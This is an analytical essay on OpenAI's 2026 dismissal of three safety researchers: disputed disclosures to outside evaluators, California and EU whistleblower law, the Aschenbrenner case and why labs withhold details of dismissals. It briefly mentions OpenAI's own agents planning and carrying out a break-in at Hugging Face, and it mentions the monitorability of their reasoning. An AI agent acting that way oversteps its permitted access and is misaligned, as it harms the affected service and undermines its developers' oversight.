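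OpenAI might be able to find a breach without the contents of the Signal chats. If the chats were about work and nobody had approved Signal, the researchers may have broken the company's rule on communication channels. Whether this justified dismissal would depend partly on how many of their colleagues did the same.

Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, was one of the two organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine the Hugging Face incident. Permission to look at records of a break-in doesn't obviously extend to the design of an unreleased model, but the subjects can overlap. If an investigator asks why OpenAI didn't notice what its agents were planning, an employee answering honestly might have to explain how readable the agents' reasoning was, and why. The published accounts don't establish whether the Signal chats had anything to do with the investigation.

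The suspected leak to The Information and the suspected disclosures to Greenblatt are separate allegations, even if the article led OpenAI to investigate both. A company looking for the source of a leak may find an unrelated breach and can fairly act on it, but it shouldn't let colleagues think it has found the leaker.

### Where the two accounts agree

The table sets out the main allegations, including those the researchers make against OpenAI.

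| Allegation | Reply | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mishandled sensitive information, more than once | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time | OpenAI's statements, without documents or the text of a rule | Disputed |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR (the reason he says OpenAI gave) | Talking to METR was his job | His role as METR's contact, but no messages | Role not in dispute; conduct disputed |
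| Balesni said too much to outside safety groups (the reason he says OpenAI gave) | He removed sensitive details, kept managers informed and shared no intellectual property | His account, but none of the materials or approvals | Contact agreed; content and permission disputed |
| Wang accessed an executive's email (the reason she says OpenAI gave) | OpenAI had given her access; she opened one message by accident and reported it | Her account, but no logs or IT requests | She agrees that she opened it; the circumstances are unconfirmed |
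| The three were behind the leak to The Information | They deny it and don't know who was | The article, whose source is unknown | Unproven suspicion |
| They gave model designs to Greenblatt | They deny breaking any rules; Greenblatt denies the allegation | Press reports, but no messages | Disputed |
| They shared a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised it with them, and it rests on a mistaken assumption | None | Rumour, known from the researchers' letter |
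| OpenAI punished them for outspokenness or work with outsiders | OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns | The timing, and the reasons the three say they received | Disputed |

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three in the same week, or that it had brought METR in to investigate. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's three recommendations: to keep the promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. It accepted that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, which Balesni had been working on. The company therefore supports the aim of his work, and the dispute is about how he pursued it.

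Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the researchers had permission. They wrote that they do not "believe" they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, which leaves room for an honest mistake. OpenAI has accused them of mishandling information and breaking its trust, but it has not said publicly whether it thinks they knew they were doing wrong.

### Sanctioned and unsanctioned sharing

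On 22 September, about a week before the dismissals, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments of its models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Others concern independence, scientific rigour, security and a clear division of responsibility, according to *OpenAI拟允许第三方机构在开发早期评估AI模型安全风险* (金融界, 2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site.

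The principles would involve outside experts much earlier. Lama Ahmad, who handles most of OpenAI's work with outside experts on safety reviews, said the company had usually brought them in shortly before a release. It now wanted them to examine training and internal evaluation as well. *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that independent auditors would also help investigate incidents. OpenAI's stated reason was that outside assessments keep the world informed and hold labs accountable for their safety claims, according to *OpenAI defende avaliações independentes da segurança da IA* (Pires, 2026).

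These principles are mainly about assessors. They aren't a list of what an employee may say to one, but they suggest a workable definition. An employee's disclosure to an outside researcher is sanctioned if it meets five conditions:

- The lab has authorised the recipient to assess its models or investigate an incident.
- The information is within the scope of that work.
- The employee uses a channel that the lab has approved.
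- Someone with the authority to permit the disclosure has done so, either for that item or for a whole category.
- The recipient has accepted the lab's terms on security and publication.

It is unsanctioned if it fails any of them, even if the employee means well and the disclosure does no harm.

An evaluator investigating a break-in might ask for a log of an agent's actions. An employee who puts the log in the audit's secure workspace has made a sanctioned disclosure. Sending it from a personal Signal account would be unsanctioned because of the channel, even though the evaluator would learn the same thing. If the employee adds a diagram of an unreleased model to explain the agent's behaviour, that content may be outside the permitted scope. A manager might approve the diagram, but the employee could later discover that only the security team had the authority to approve it.

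The definition fits Korbak's work fairly well, since METR was an authorised recipient and the questions are about scope and channel. It fits Balesni's less well, because talks between companies about a joint commitment are not an assessment. His contacts would need some other authorisation, which the support he describes from senior staff could have provided. The definition doesn't cover Wang's email, because she is accused of reading something, not sharing it.

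The principles OpenAI published on 22 September can't settle the case, because much of the conduct probably happened before then. METR had finished its main report in August, and The Information's article came out on 1 September. OpenAI may already have had similar internal rules. If it didn't, it would be unfair to judge the researchers' earlier messages by principles they couldn't yet have read.

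An unsanctioned disclosure is simply one the lab didn't permit. An employee might be right to share evidence of a serious danger without permission, though whether the law would protect them is a separate question. A lab can also approve a disclosure that turns out to be careless.

### Were the rules still being written?

The researchers' premise is that they were doing new work while OpenAI was still deciding how to govern it. OpenAI's public documents give this some support. An earlier post on external testing described three forms of collaboration with outsiders: independent evaluations of a model's capabilities and risks, reviews of the company's methods, and tests by subject experts. An inquiry into a break-in by OpenAI's own agents doesn't fit neatly into any of them. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, offered advice on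 designing valid evaluations, which is a different task from helping investigators understand an incident.

OpenAI also acknowledged that some of its procedures needed work. In a post about outside cybersecurity evaluations, it promised to review within weeks how it agrees on their scope, sets expectations for monitoring and handling credentials, and reports incidents. This supports the researchers only indirectly, because the review was about running dangerous tests safely. OpenAI could revise its rules for test environments without changing its rules on confidential documents.

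OpenAI already had rules on confidential information, including the bans on unauthorised disclosure and unapproved channels that it had published in January. These rules still apply to a new kind of project. If anything, an employee who knows that the policy on evaluators is unfinished has more reason to ask before sharing something. In the letter, the researchers insist that Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which implies that policies existed.

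OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Staff who remembered the case would have known that OpenAI might dismiss people for sharing documents informally, but not where the limit was, because he and the company disagreed about whether the document was sensitive.

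OpenAI's premise that its policies were clear is therefore plausible for some conduct and doubtful for the rest. An employee at a frontier lab doesn't need a special policy on evaluators to know not to send an outsider the design of an unreleased model over a private app. If OpenAI can prove that this happened, the argument that its policies were still developing is a poor defence. It is a much better defence for a point of contact who answers an auditor's question and later learns that the answer was slightly out of scope.

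A rule can be clear in its wording but unclear in how managers apply it. A written ban on unapproved apps is clear, but if managers themselves use Signal to talk to evaluators, staff will reasonably conclude that the company tolerates it. The researchers make a version of this argument when they write that conduct considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. Testing that claim would require comparing their messages with those of colleagues who kept their jobs.

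Judging by the public evidence, OpenAI probably had a clear general rule against unauthorised disclosure, but its practice for deciding what counted as authorised was unclear. That would explain how both sides can sound sincere. This explanation fits Wang's case least, because Wang's defence depends on a failure by the IT department rather than a change in the rules.

### Guidance to staff since the dismissals

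On Wednesday 7 October, the day before the researchers published their letter, an OpenAI research leader sent staff a memo about it. The company later gave the memo to NPR without naming its author. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In its public statement two days later, OpenAI added that it encouraged spirited and critical debate about safety.

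These messages tell employees that they may disagree with the company, but they are less helpful to someone who wants to know what to send an evaluator. The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. By agreeing with their recommendations, OpenAI seems to have accepted that such guidance would be useful, though not necessarily that the old rules were unclear.

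OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out more detailed arrangements. It announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, their safeguards and the company's monitoring systems. The protocols cover scope, a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. A fixed place to work and an agreed scope should remove some of the uncertainty that Korbak describes. The rules on conflicts also matter because people move between labs and evaluators, as Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, did.

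The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also found that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. No public evidence shows that the dismissals caused the narrower terms. OpenAI may have found, when writing the contracts, that it had promised more than its security team would accept.

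The pilot also leaves out many people OpenAI's researchers might want to consult. Redwood Research is not one of the four assessors, and neither are the other labs whose agreement Balesni was seeking. OpenAI does not appear to have published guidance on what its staff may tell them.

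## When a dismissal is enforcement and when it is retaliation

A dismissal is enforcement if the lab fired the employee for breaking a conduct rule, and retaliation if it fired them for raising a concern or making a protected disclosure. If it was retaliation, any other reason the lab gives is a pretext. Because the distinction depends on the lab's motive, a dismissal can be retaliation even if the employee did break a rule.

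Suppose an engineer tells California's Attorney General that a lab has hidden a dangerous incident, and in the same month breaks a rule by emailing a work document home. If the lab usually gives only a warning for that, but dismisses the engineer because of the report, it has retaliated. The report doesn't make the engineer immune to dismissal, though. A lab can dismiss a whistleblower for selling model weights, as it would any other employee who sold them.

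Companies can promise more protection than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* defines retaliation as any adverse action taken against someone for using their rights under the policy, or meant to discourage people from raising concerns. This includes subtle actions, such as isolating a colleague. The policy covers good-faith concerns about AI safety even if nobody has broken a law, so a dismissal could violate the policy and still be legal.

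### California's general whistleblower law

Whether the law protects an employee depends on who they are, what they disclose and whom they tell. The main California rule is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of a law or regulation, but doesn't have to be right. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) reproduces the list of permitted recipients: a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

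Courts have read section 1102.5 broadly. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, a nightclub employee had complained to the owner about unpaid wages, and the California Supreme Court held that the law protected the complaint even if the owner already knew about the problem. An AI researcher can therefore rely on the section after confronting the manager who caused a violation. Seyfarth notes that the law also protects people whose employer only believes that they have blown the whistle.

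According to Tofigh Law, the section doesn't protect employees who reveal trade secrets, and at an AI lab, evidence of wrongdoing may contain many of them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they confidentially pass such information to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't stop their employer from firing them.

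For safety researchers, the bigger problem is that section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a lab whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think people can easily get around, misrepresents the test results and carries on. Bullock and Arnold wrote before California passed its frontier AI law, and they doubted that the lab's conduct was clearly illegal or that an employee fired after reporting it to the government could have challenged the dismissal.

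### What SB 53 added

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), fills part of this gap by protecting some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's work creates a catastrophic risk that puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

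The law sets a high bar for a catastrophic risk. It must be foreseeable that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
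- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Employees will find this hard to apply, because nobody can reliably predict how many people a new kind of failure would hurt. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in as an example, and says it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had seen the risk and warned the government beforehand.

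This route is open only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. A court could still limit it to part of a lab's safety team. Contractors, whom labs often hire to test models, have no protection. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

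Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. This list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though labs must report critical safety incidents there. The law might therefore not protect an employee who warned only that office about a danger, without alleging a violation.

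Reporting a violation of SB 53 itself is much simpler, because it counts as a violation of law under section 1102.5, which any employee can report. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who discovers that such a lab skipped a test promised in its framework can report that without estimating how many people might die.

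Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The lab must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director accused in the report. Labs must also give staff written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

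The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must have reasonable cause for their belief to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the lab dismissed them. Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove, since an employee who sues has to show that the company knew, or at least suspected, who made the report.

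From 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the disclosures that covered employees have made to the office. The disclosures are exempt from public records requests. The report may show whether lab staff use this route, but not whether anyone lost their job afterwards, unless the Attorney General chooses to include that.

### Public disclosure in Europe and the federal bill

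Neither California law protects an employee who goes to the press. The EU whistleblower directive sometimes does. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the law may protect a public disclosure in these circumstances:

- The employee first reported the concern internally or to a competent authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
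- The employee reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

The first item slightly overstates the directive's protection. An internal report is not enough, because the employee must also have gone to a public authority and given it time to respond, normally three months. The directive mainly covers breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, so an employee with a general worry about a model might not qualify. A researcher in San Francisco normally couldn't rely on it at all.

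The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a lab's model weights. Companies could not use contracts to make staff waive these rights. A worker who proved retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

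The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and its announcement doesn't mention the amendment. Congress had not yet enacted either measure.

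### What each side has to prove

In a lawsuit under section 1102.5, the burden of proof moves from the employee to the employer:

1. The employee must show that the protected disclosure was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal. It doesn't have to be the main reason.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

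The California Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, had reported a supervisor's alleged scheme to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The court held that a whistleblower doesn't have to prove that the employer's reason was a pretext. SB 53 uses the same two steps for covered employees who report a danger.

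"Clear and convincing" means highly probable, which is a higher standard than the employee has to meet. In the example of the engineer who emailed a document home, the lab can easily prove the breach from its logs, but it also has to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer for that breach alone. It would probably lose if it had let five colleagues off with a warning for the same thing, and probably win if it had dismissed all five, even if its managers were furious about the report to the Attorney General.

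This is a large exception to at-will employment. A lab normally needs no reason to dismiss someone, but here it may have to prove that it had a good one. It may be unable to do that without records of how it handled similar breaches.

The fines are small for a company of this size. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A lawsuit is a greater threat because a court can award damages and legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating.

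### One fact, four recipients

Suppose a researcher at a large Californian lab learns that the lab skipped a cyberattack test before releasing a model. In one version, the lab had promised the test in its published framework, so skipping it violated SB 53. In the other, the lab had made no such promise and broke no law, but the researcher reasonably believes the model poses a catastrophic risk. The table shows whom California's whistleblower laws protect in each version.

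| Recipient | The lab broke its framework | Catastrophic danger, but no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| Attorney General | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| Outside evaluator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Journalist | Nobody | Nobody |

A researcher who tells a manager about skipped tests is protected even if reporting them is part of the job. The researcher can also go to the Attorney General, who can do more about a hidden violation, without telling the lab first. Leaving out technical details that the Attorney General doesn't need would be safer, because of the exception for trade secrets.

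The evaluator may understand the missing test better than either of them, but isn't one of the recipients listed in these whistleblower laws. If the lab had authorised the conversation, the researcher would have broken no conduct rule, but the lab could still have dismissed them in anger at the evaluator's findings without violating those laws. The researcher might have a claim if the lab dismissed them because it feared they would go to the Attorney General next, since section 1102.5 also covers suspected and expected disclosures.

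A journalist could make the lapse public, which none of the others is likely to do quickly. In California, the researcher would have no whistleblower protection for telling a journalist, however serious the danger. The order of disclosure may also matter. If the researcher goes to the Attorney General first and then to a newspaper, a lab that dismisses them will have to show that it did so because of the leak and not the report.

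### Should the law protect disclosures to evaluators?

In a post about the 2026 dismissals, which Nolan quotes at length, Charlie Bullock writes that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. The wording of both statutes supports this. Bullock also argues that the law "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures to outside safety organisations.

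Bullock didn't defend the policy claim in the quoted post, but Bullock's 2025 article with Arnold suggests a reason for it. An overly broad law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without being punished. Anyone can call their organisation a safety group, and a private group may have weak security, friends at rival labs and no legal duty to keep what it learns confidential. Government agencies have public duties, and employees can already go to them.

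LawAI's analysis of SB 53 found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a lab hasn't broken the law, and that both the Attorney General's office and the Office of Emergency Services need more specialist expertise. An employee might therefore send a careful warning to an office that can't assess it or act on it.

A narrower proposal would protect only disclosures to evaluators that a public body had approved and that had to keep secrets. *A Right to Warn*, a June 2024 letter by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already asked labs to let employees take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". It accepted that labs should be able to protect their trade secrets.

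The case for extending protection to employees who share secrets with evaluators rests partly on the premise that evaluators can be trusted with secrets, since labs already give them access. The objection is that this trust covers only particular records for a particular purpose. A law could meet much of this objection by protecting employees only when they share information the evaluator needs to assess a safety risk, though employees would then have to judge what that includes.

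Another premise is that evaluators understand the risks better than officials do. That is often true, but their expertise doesn't give them the power to make a lab stop. The government could remain the recipient of the reports and hire experts or ask evaluators for advice on them. This would take time, and some dangers may arise sooner.

The most persuasive premise is that evaluators can't do their job if labs punish staff for speaking frankly to them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), notes that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on working with outside evaluators two days before the company dismissed the three researchers. It accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, so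 they aren't neutral, and their accusation assumes that the disputed conversations were the kind OpenAI had promised to allow.

A serious objection is that such a law could reduce evaluators' access, because labs mostly invite them voluntarily. If every invitation gave staff a protected way to share confidential information, some labs would invite fewer evaluators or keep staff away from them. Legislators could prevent this by making outside evaluation compulsory, but that would be a much bigger reform than changing a whistleblower law.

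Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, in a reply to *A Right to Warn* reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, argued that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that this could be dangerous and damage trust inside labs. That is a good objection to a general right to publish secrets. It has less force against a rule that protects employees who truthfully answer an evaluator's questions in an investigation the lab has already authorised. Such a rule seems worth having, and the lab could still punish someone who volunteered an unrelated product plan.

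### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about the motive. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. OpenAI had also dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo couldn't establish what either researcher had allegedly leaked.

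Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop spies, particularly from China, from stealing model weights and algorithmic secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He said this made the company's leaders very unhappy and that HR gave him an official warning for it. When OpenAI dismissed him several months later, it allegedly told him that the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

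Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's official reason for firing him was the brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier. He said he had removed the confidential information first. According to thezvi's summary of the interview, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) by 2027 or 2028, which Aschenbrenner considered public knowledge. The company also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document, and it objected to what he had told outsiders about AI policy.

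He suspected other motives too. Investigators had asked about his loyalty and what he had done when the board removed Sam Altman. He had refused to sign the staff letter calling for the board to resign. The dismissal also came just before he was due to receive equity worth close to $1 million. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

OpenAI denied his central claim. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

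Both sides accept that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns and that OpenAI dismissed him, and he admits sharing the document. But neither the document nor the memo appears to be public, and no court or regulator is known to have decided whether the document was sensitive or why OpenAI dismissed him. The remark about the memo would be strong evidence if someone else confirmed it, but the only account of it is his.

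If the remark is accurate, the case shows that a dismissal can be retaliation even when the employee broke a rule. Even if sharing the document was a breach, OpenAI would by its own account have only warned him if he hadn't written the memo, so it could hardly prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

He might still have lost in court. Section 1102.5 would have required reasonable cause to believe that the memo revealed a violation of law, and poor security isn't necessarily illegal. SB 53 didn't exist yet. The proposed federal act would fit his case much better, because it expressly covers security weaknesses that could let foreign countries steal model weights.

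### Evidence of the real motive

A dismissal soon after a report looks suspicious, and section 98.6 of California's Labor Code presumes retaliation, unless the employer rebuts it, when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected conduct. But safety researchers often raise concerns, and if someone does so every month, any dismissal will come within a month of a concern, whatever caused it. Timing alone can't show who is right in a case that Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objection to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to the objection, while the executive denies the discrimination.

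How the lab treated comparable staff is better evidence, because it helps show what the lab would have done without the reports. Suppose 20 employees used an unapproved messaging app for similar work, two of them had reported the lab to the Attorney General, and the lab dismissed only those two. If the choice had nothing to do with the reports, the chance of picking that pair would be 1 in 190, or about 0.5%. The lab would need to point to some other difference, such as more sensitive messages.

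In October 2026, 20 House Democrats sought some of this evidence in a letter to Altman that called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. It would be at least as useful to know who had shared similar information and kept their job.

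If a lab's later statements don't match the written reason it gave on the day of the dismissal, it may be searching for a justification that will hold up, or it may have found more evidence. The dates on its investigation records can help show which. When a lab gives its reason orally, as Korbak says happened to him, the two sides can dispute what it said.

Earlier warnings can be evidence of either enforcement or retaliation. If a lab had twice told a researcher to stop sending files to outsiders, it would be much easier to believe that the lab dismissed the researcher for doing so again. A warning for telling the board about poor security, like the one Aschenbrenner says he received, is evidence that the company objected to the disclosure itself. The lack of a warning means little when the breach is very serious, since few employers would let someone off with a warning for selling model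 weights.

How the investigation began can also help distinguish enforcement from retaliation. Retaliation is less likely if a security alert led to the employee before anyone knew about their report, and more likely if managers learned of the report and then had someone search months of the employee's messages for a breach. Even then, the search may turn up something serious enough that the lab would have dismissed anyone for it.

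## Why labs withhold names and details

Frontier AI labs rarely explain why they withhold details of dismissals. In the WIRED report excerpted by Slashdot, OpenAI gives no reason for withholding the name and trades of the employee it dismissed over prediction-market bets. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI defended its dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust", but this doesn't explain why it withheld what they did.

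OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy comes closest to explaining why labs withhold names and details. In it, OpenAI cites privacy and its legal obligations as limits on how much of the outcome it will share with the person who made a report. It makes no commitment to inform the public, and the same limits presumably apply more strongly to outsiders. The other reasons in this section are inferences from the law and ordinary employment practice, and the labs may not have had them in mind.

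### The employee's privacy

A dismissal for misconduct can affect someone for years, and most lab employees have no public role. Outsiders usually learn little from a name about whether a lab enforces its rules fairly. On these assumptions, the lab should withhold the employee's name.

California law gives labs a reason to withhold names and details, though it doesn't ban disclosure outright. The right to privacy in the state constitution applies to private companies as well as the government, but an employee who sues must show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that the lab seriously invaded it. An employee can also sue over the public disclosure of private facts. A lab could lose that case even if its announcement was accurate, unless the facts were of legitimate public concern, as the theft of a dangerous model's weights probably would be and a $20 bet might not.

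In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to publish personal data only if it has a lawful basis, and only as much as its purpose requires. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation would cover a dismissal at a lab's Dublin office, but not normally one in San Francisco. It doesn't apply to information that nobody could reasonably be expected to trace to a person, such as a yearly total of dismissals for leaking at a company with thousands of staff.

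Privacy is also a weak reason for silence when the employee has publicly asked for an explanation. In its 9 October statement, OpenAI named the three researchers as "Jasmine, Mikita, and Tomek", according to CBS News, but did not describe what any of them had done. By then they had published their names and their own accounts of why they were fired. OpenAI might still have had to protect other people, such as the executive whose email Wang opened.

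### The risk of a defamation suit

A company that publicly accuses someone of stealing secrets can be sued for defamation if the accusation is false, and even a weak suit costs money to defend, so its lawyers usually advise it to say little.

In California, truth is a complete defence to defamation. A qualified privilege also protects statements a company makes without malice to people who share a legitimate interest in the subject. Fidji Simo's message to staff about the prediction-market bets probably qualified, since employees have an interest in knowing that the company enforces its ban. A post on X is less likely to qualify because most of its readers have no such interest, so a lab that makes a public statement has to rely mainly on the truth defence.

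A lab avoids most of the risk of a defamation suit by leaving out the employee's name, because a person can generally sue only if readers could tell who the statement was about. For example, a lab could say "We dismissed an employee for betting on our launch dates" with little risk if readers can't identify the employee.

Once the names are public, vagueness protects the company more than the employee. A future employer who reads that someone "mishandled sensitive information" can imagine anything from a misfiled email to the sale of model weights, and the employee can't disprove an unspecified charge. Korbak and colleagues objected to the "very public manner" of their dismissal and the lack of clarity about the grounds. A specific accusation would have been riskier for OpenAI, but the dismissed employees could have answered it.

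### Court cases and police inquiries

A lab may need to stay silent while police investigate. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company then installed a camera there, which the FBI says filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors said he had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported. If OpenAI had announced the discovery immediately, it might not have captured the footage, and a suspect would have had a reason to leave early.

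Lawyers are cautious about a company's public statements on a firing, because a dismissed employee who sues can use any inconsistency in them as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

This reason applies only for a time, however. Prosecutors made the complaint against Alfozan public on 13 October, and OpenAI then confirmed that it had found the device, called the FBI and dismissed the employee. OpenAI has not disclosed any referral to the authorities in the prediction-market case, more than nine months after the news came out. An investigation can take that long, but a lab could at least say that it has referred a case, unless prosecutors have asked for secrecy.

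### Witnesses and detection methods

Some investigations begin with a tip from a colleague, and in a team of five, describing how the lab learned about a leak could expose that colleague. OpenAI's policy allows only people who need to know to see what was reported. For staff in the EU, the company also promises not to reveal who made a report, or details that could identify them, without their explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Protecting the person who made the report can justify withholding how the lab found out, and sometimes the name of the accused, but it hardly justifies withholding which rule the employee broke.

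A lab may also want to hide how it catches people. If it gives each employee a slightly different version of a memo and then announces that this exposed a leaker, the next leaker will paraphrase. But publicizing detection can also deter people. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the recording device and trace it to an employee. The criminal complaint cited security footage and Alfozan's searches for meeting rooms and calendars in a workplace tool. A lab can still publish the rule, the conduct and the penalty while keeping its detection method secret.

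### The leaked information itself

A lab can make a leak worse by confirming what was leaked. If OpenAI had announced that someone revealed a particular feature of its Astra model, rivals would have learned that the rumoured feature was real. The company also has a legal reason to be cautious, because the law protects trade secrets only while their owner makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret.

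The need to keep secrets from rivals justifies withholding the content of a secret, but not usually its category. A rival would learn almost nothing from phrases such as "a design for an unreleased model" or "a launch date." Some secrets also expire quickly. A launch date, for example, is no longer secret on the day of the launch.

OpenAI has published this kind of description when it wanted to. In October 2026 it alleged that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts. The files allegedly included device images, engineering data and supplier information, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026). Apple replied that it had found no confidential OpenAI information and had asked for more specific details. OpenAI took the dispute to court the following month, according to The Straits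 Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

A company that sues has to allege facts, and California law very strongly protects statements in court proceedings from defamation claims. So OpenAI had reasons to be specific about Apple that it doesn't have after an ordinary dismissal. But if it can safely publish the number and type of files in the Apple case, the files' secrecy doesn't explain why it published neither after the dismissal.

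### The company's reputation

The details of a dismissal might reveal weak security, a harsh manager, or that the leaked document was embarrassing rather than dangerous. Any company would prefer to keep such details private, but that preference is no reason for outsiders to accept the silence, since they often have the most to learn from facts that embarrass the company. Nolan sees the three researchers' dismissals as a sign that the labs themselves still control how much outsiders hear about safety incidents.

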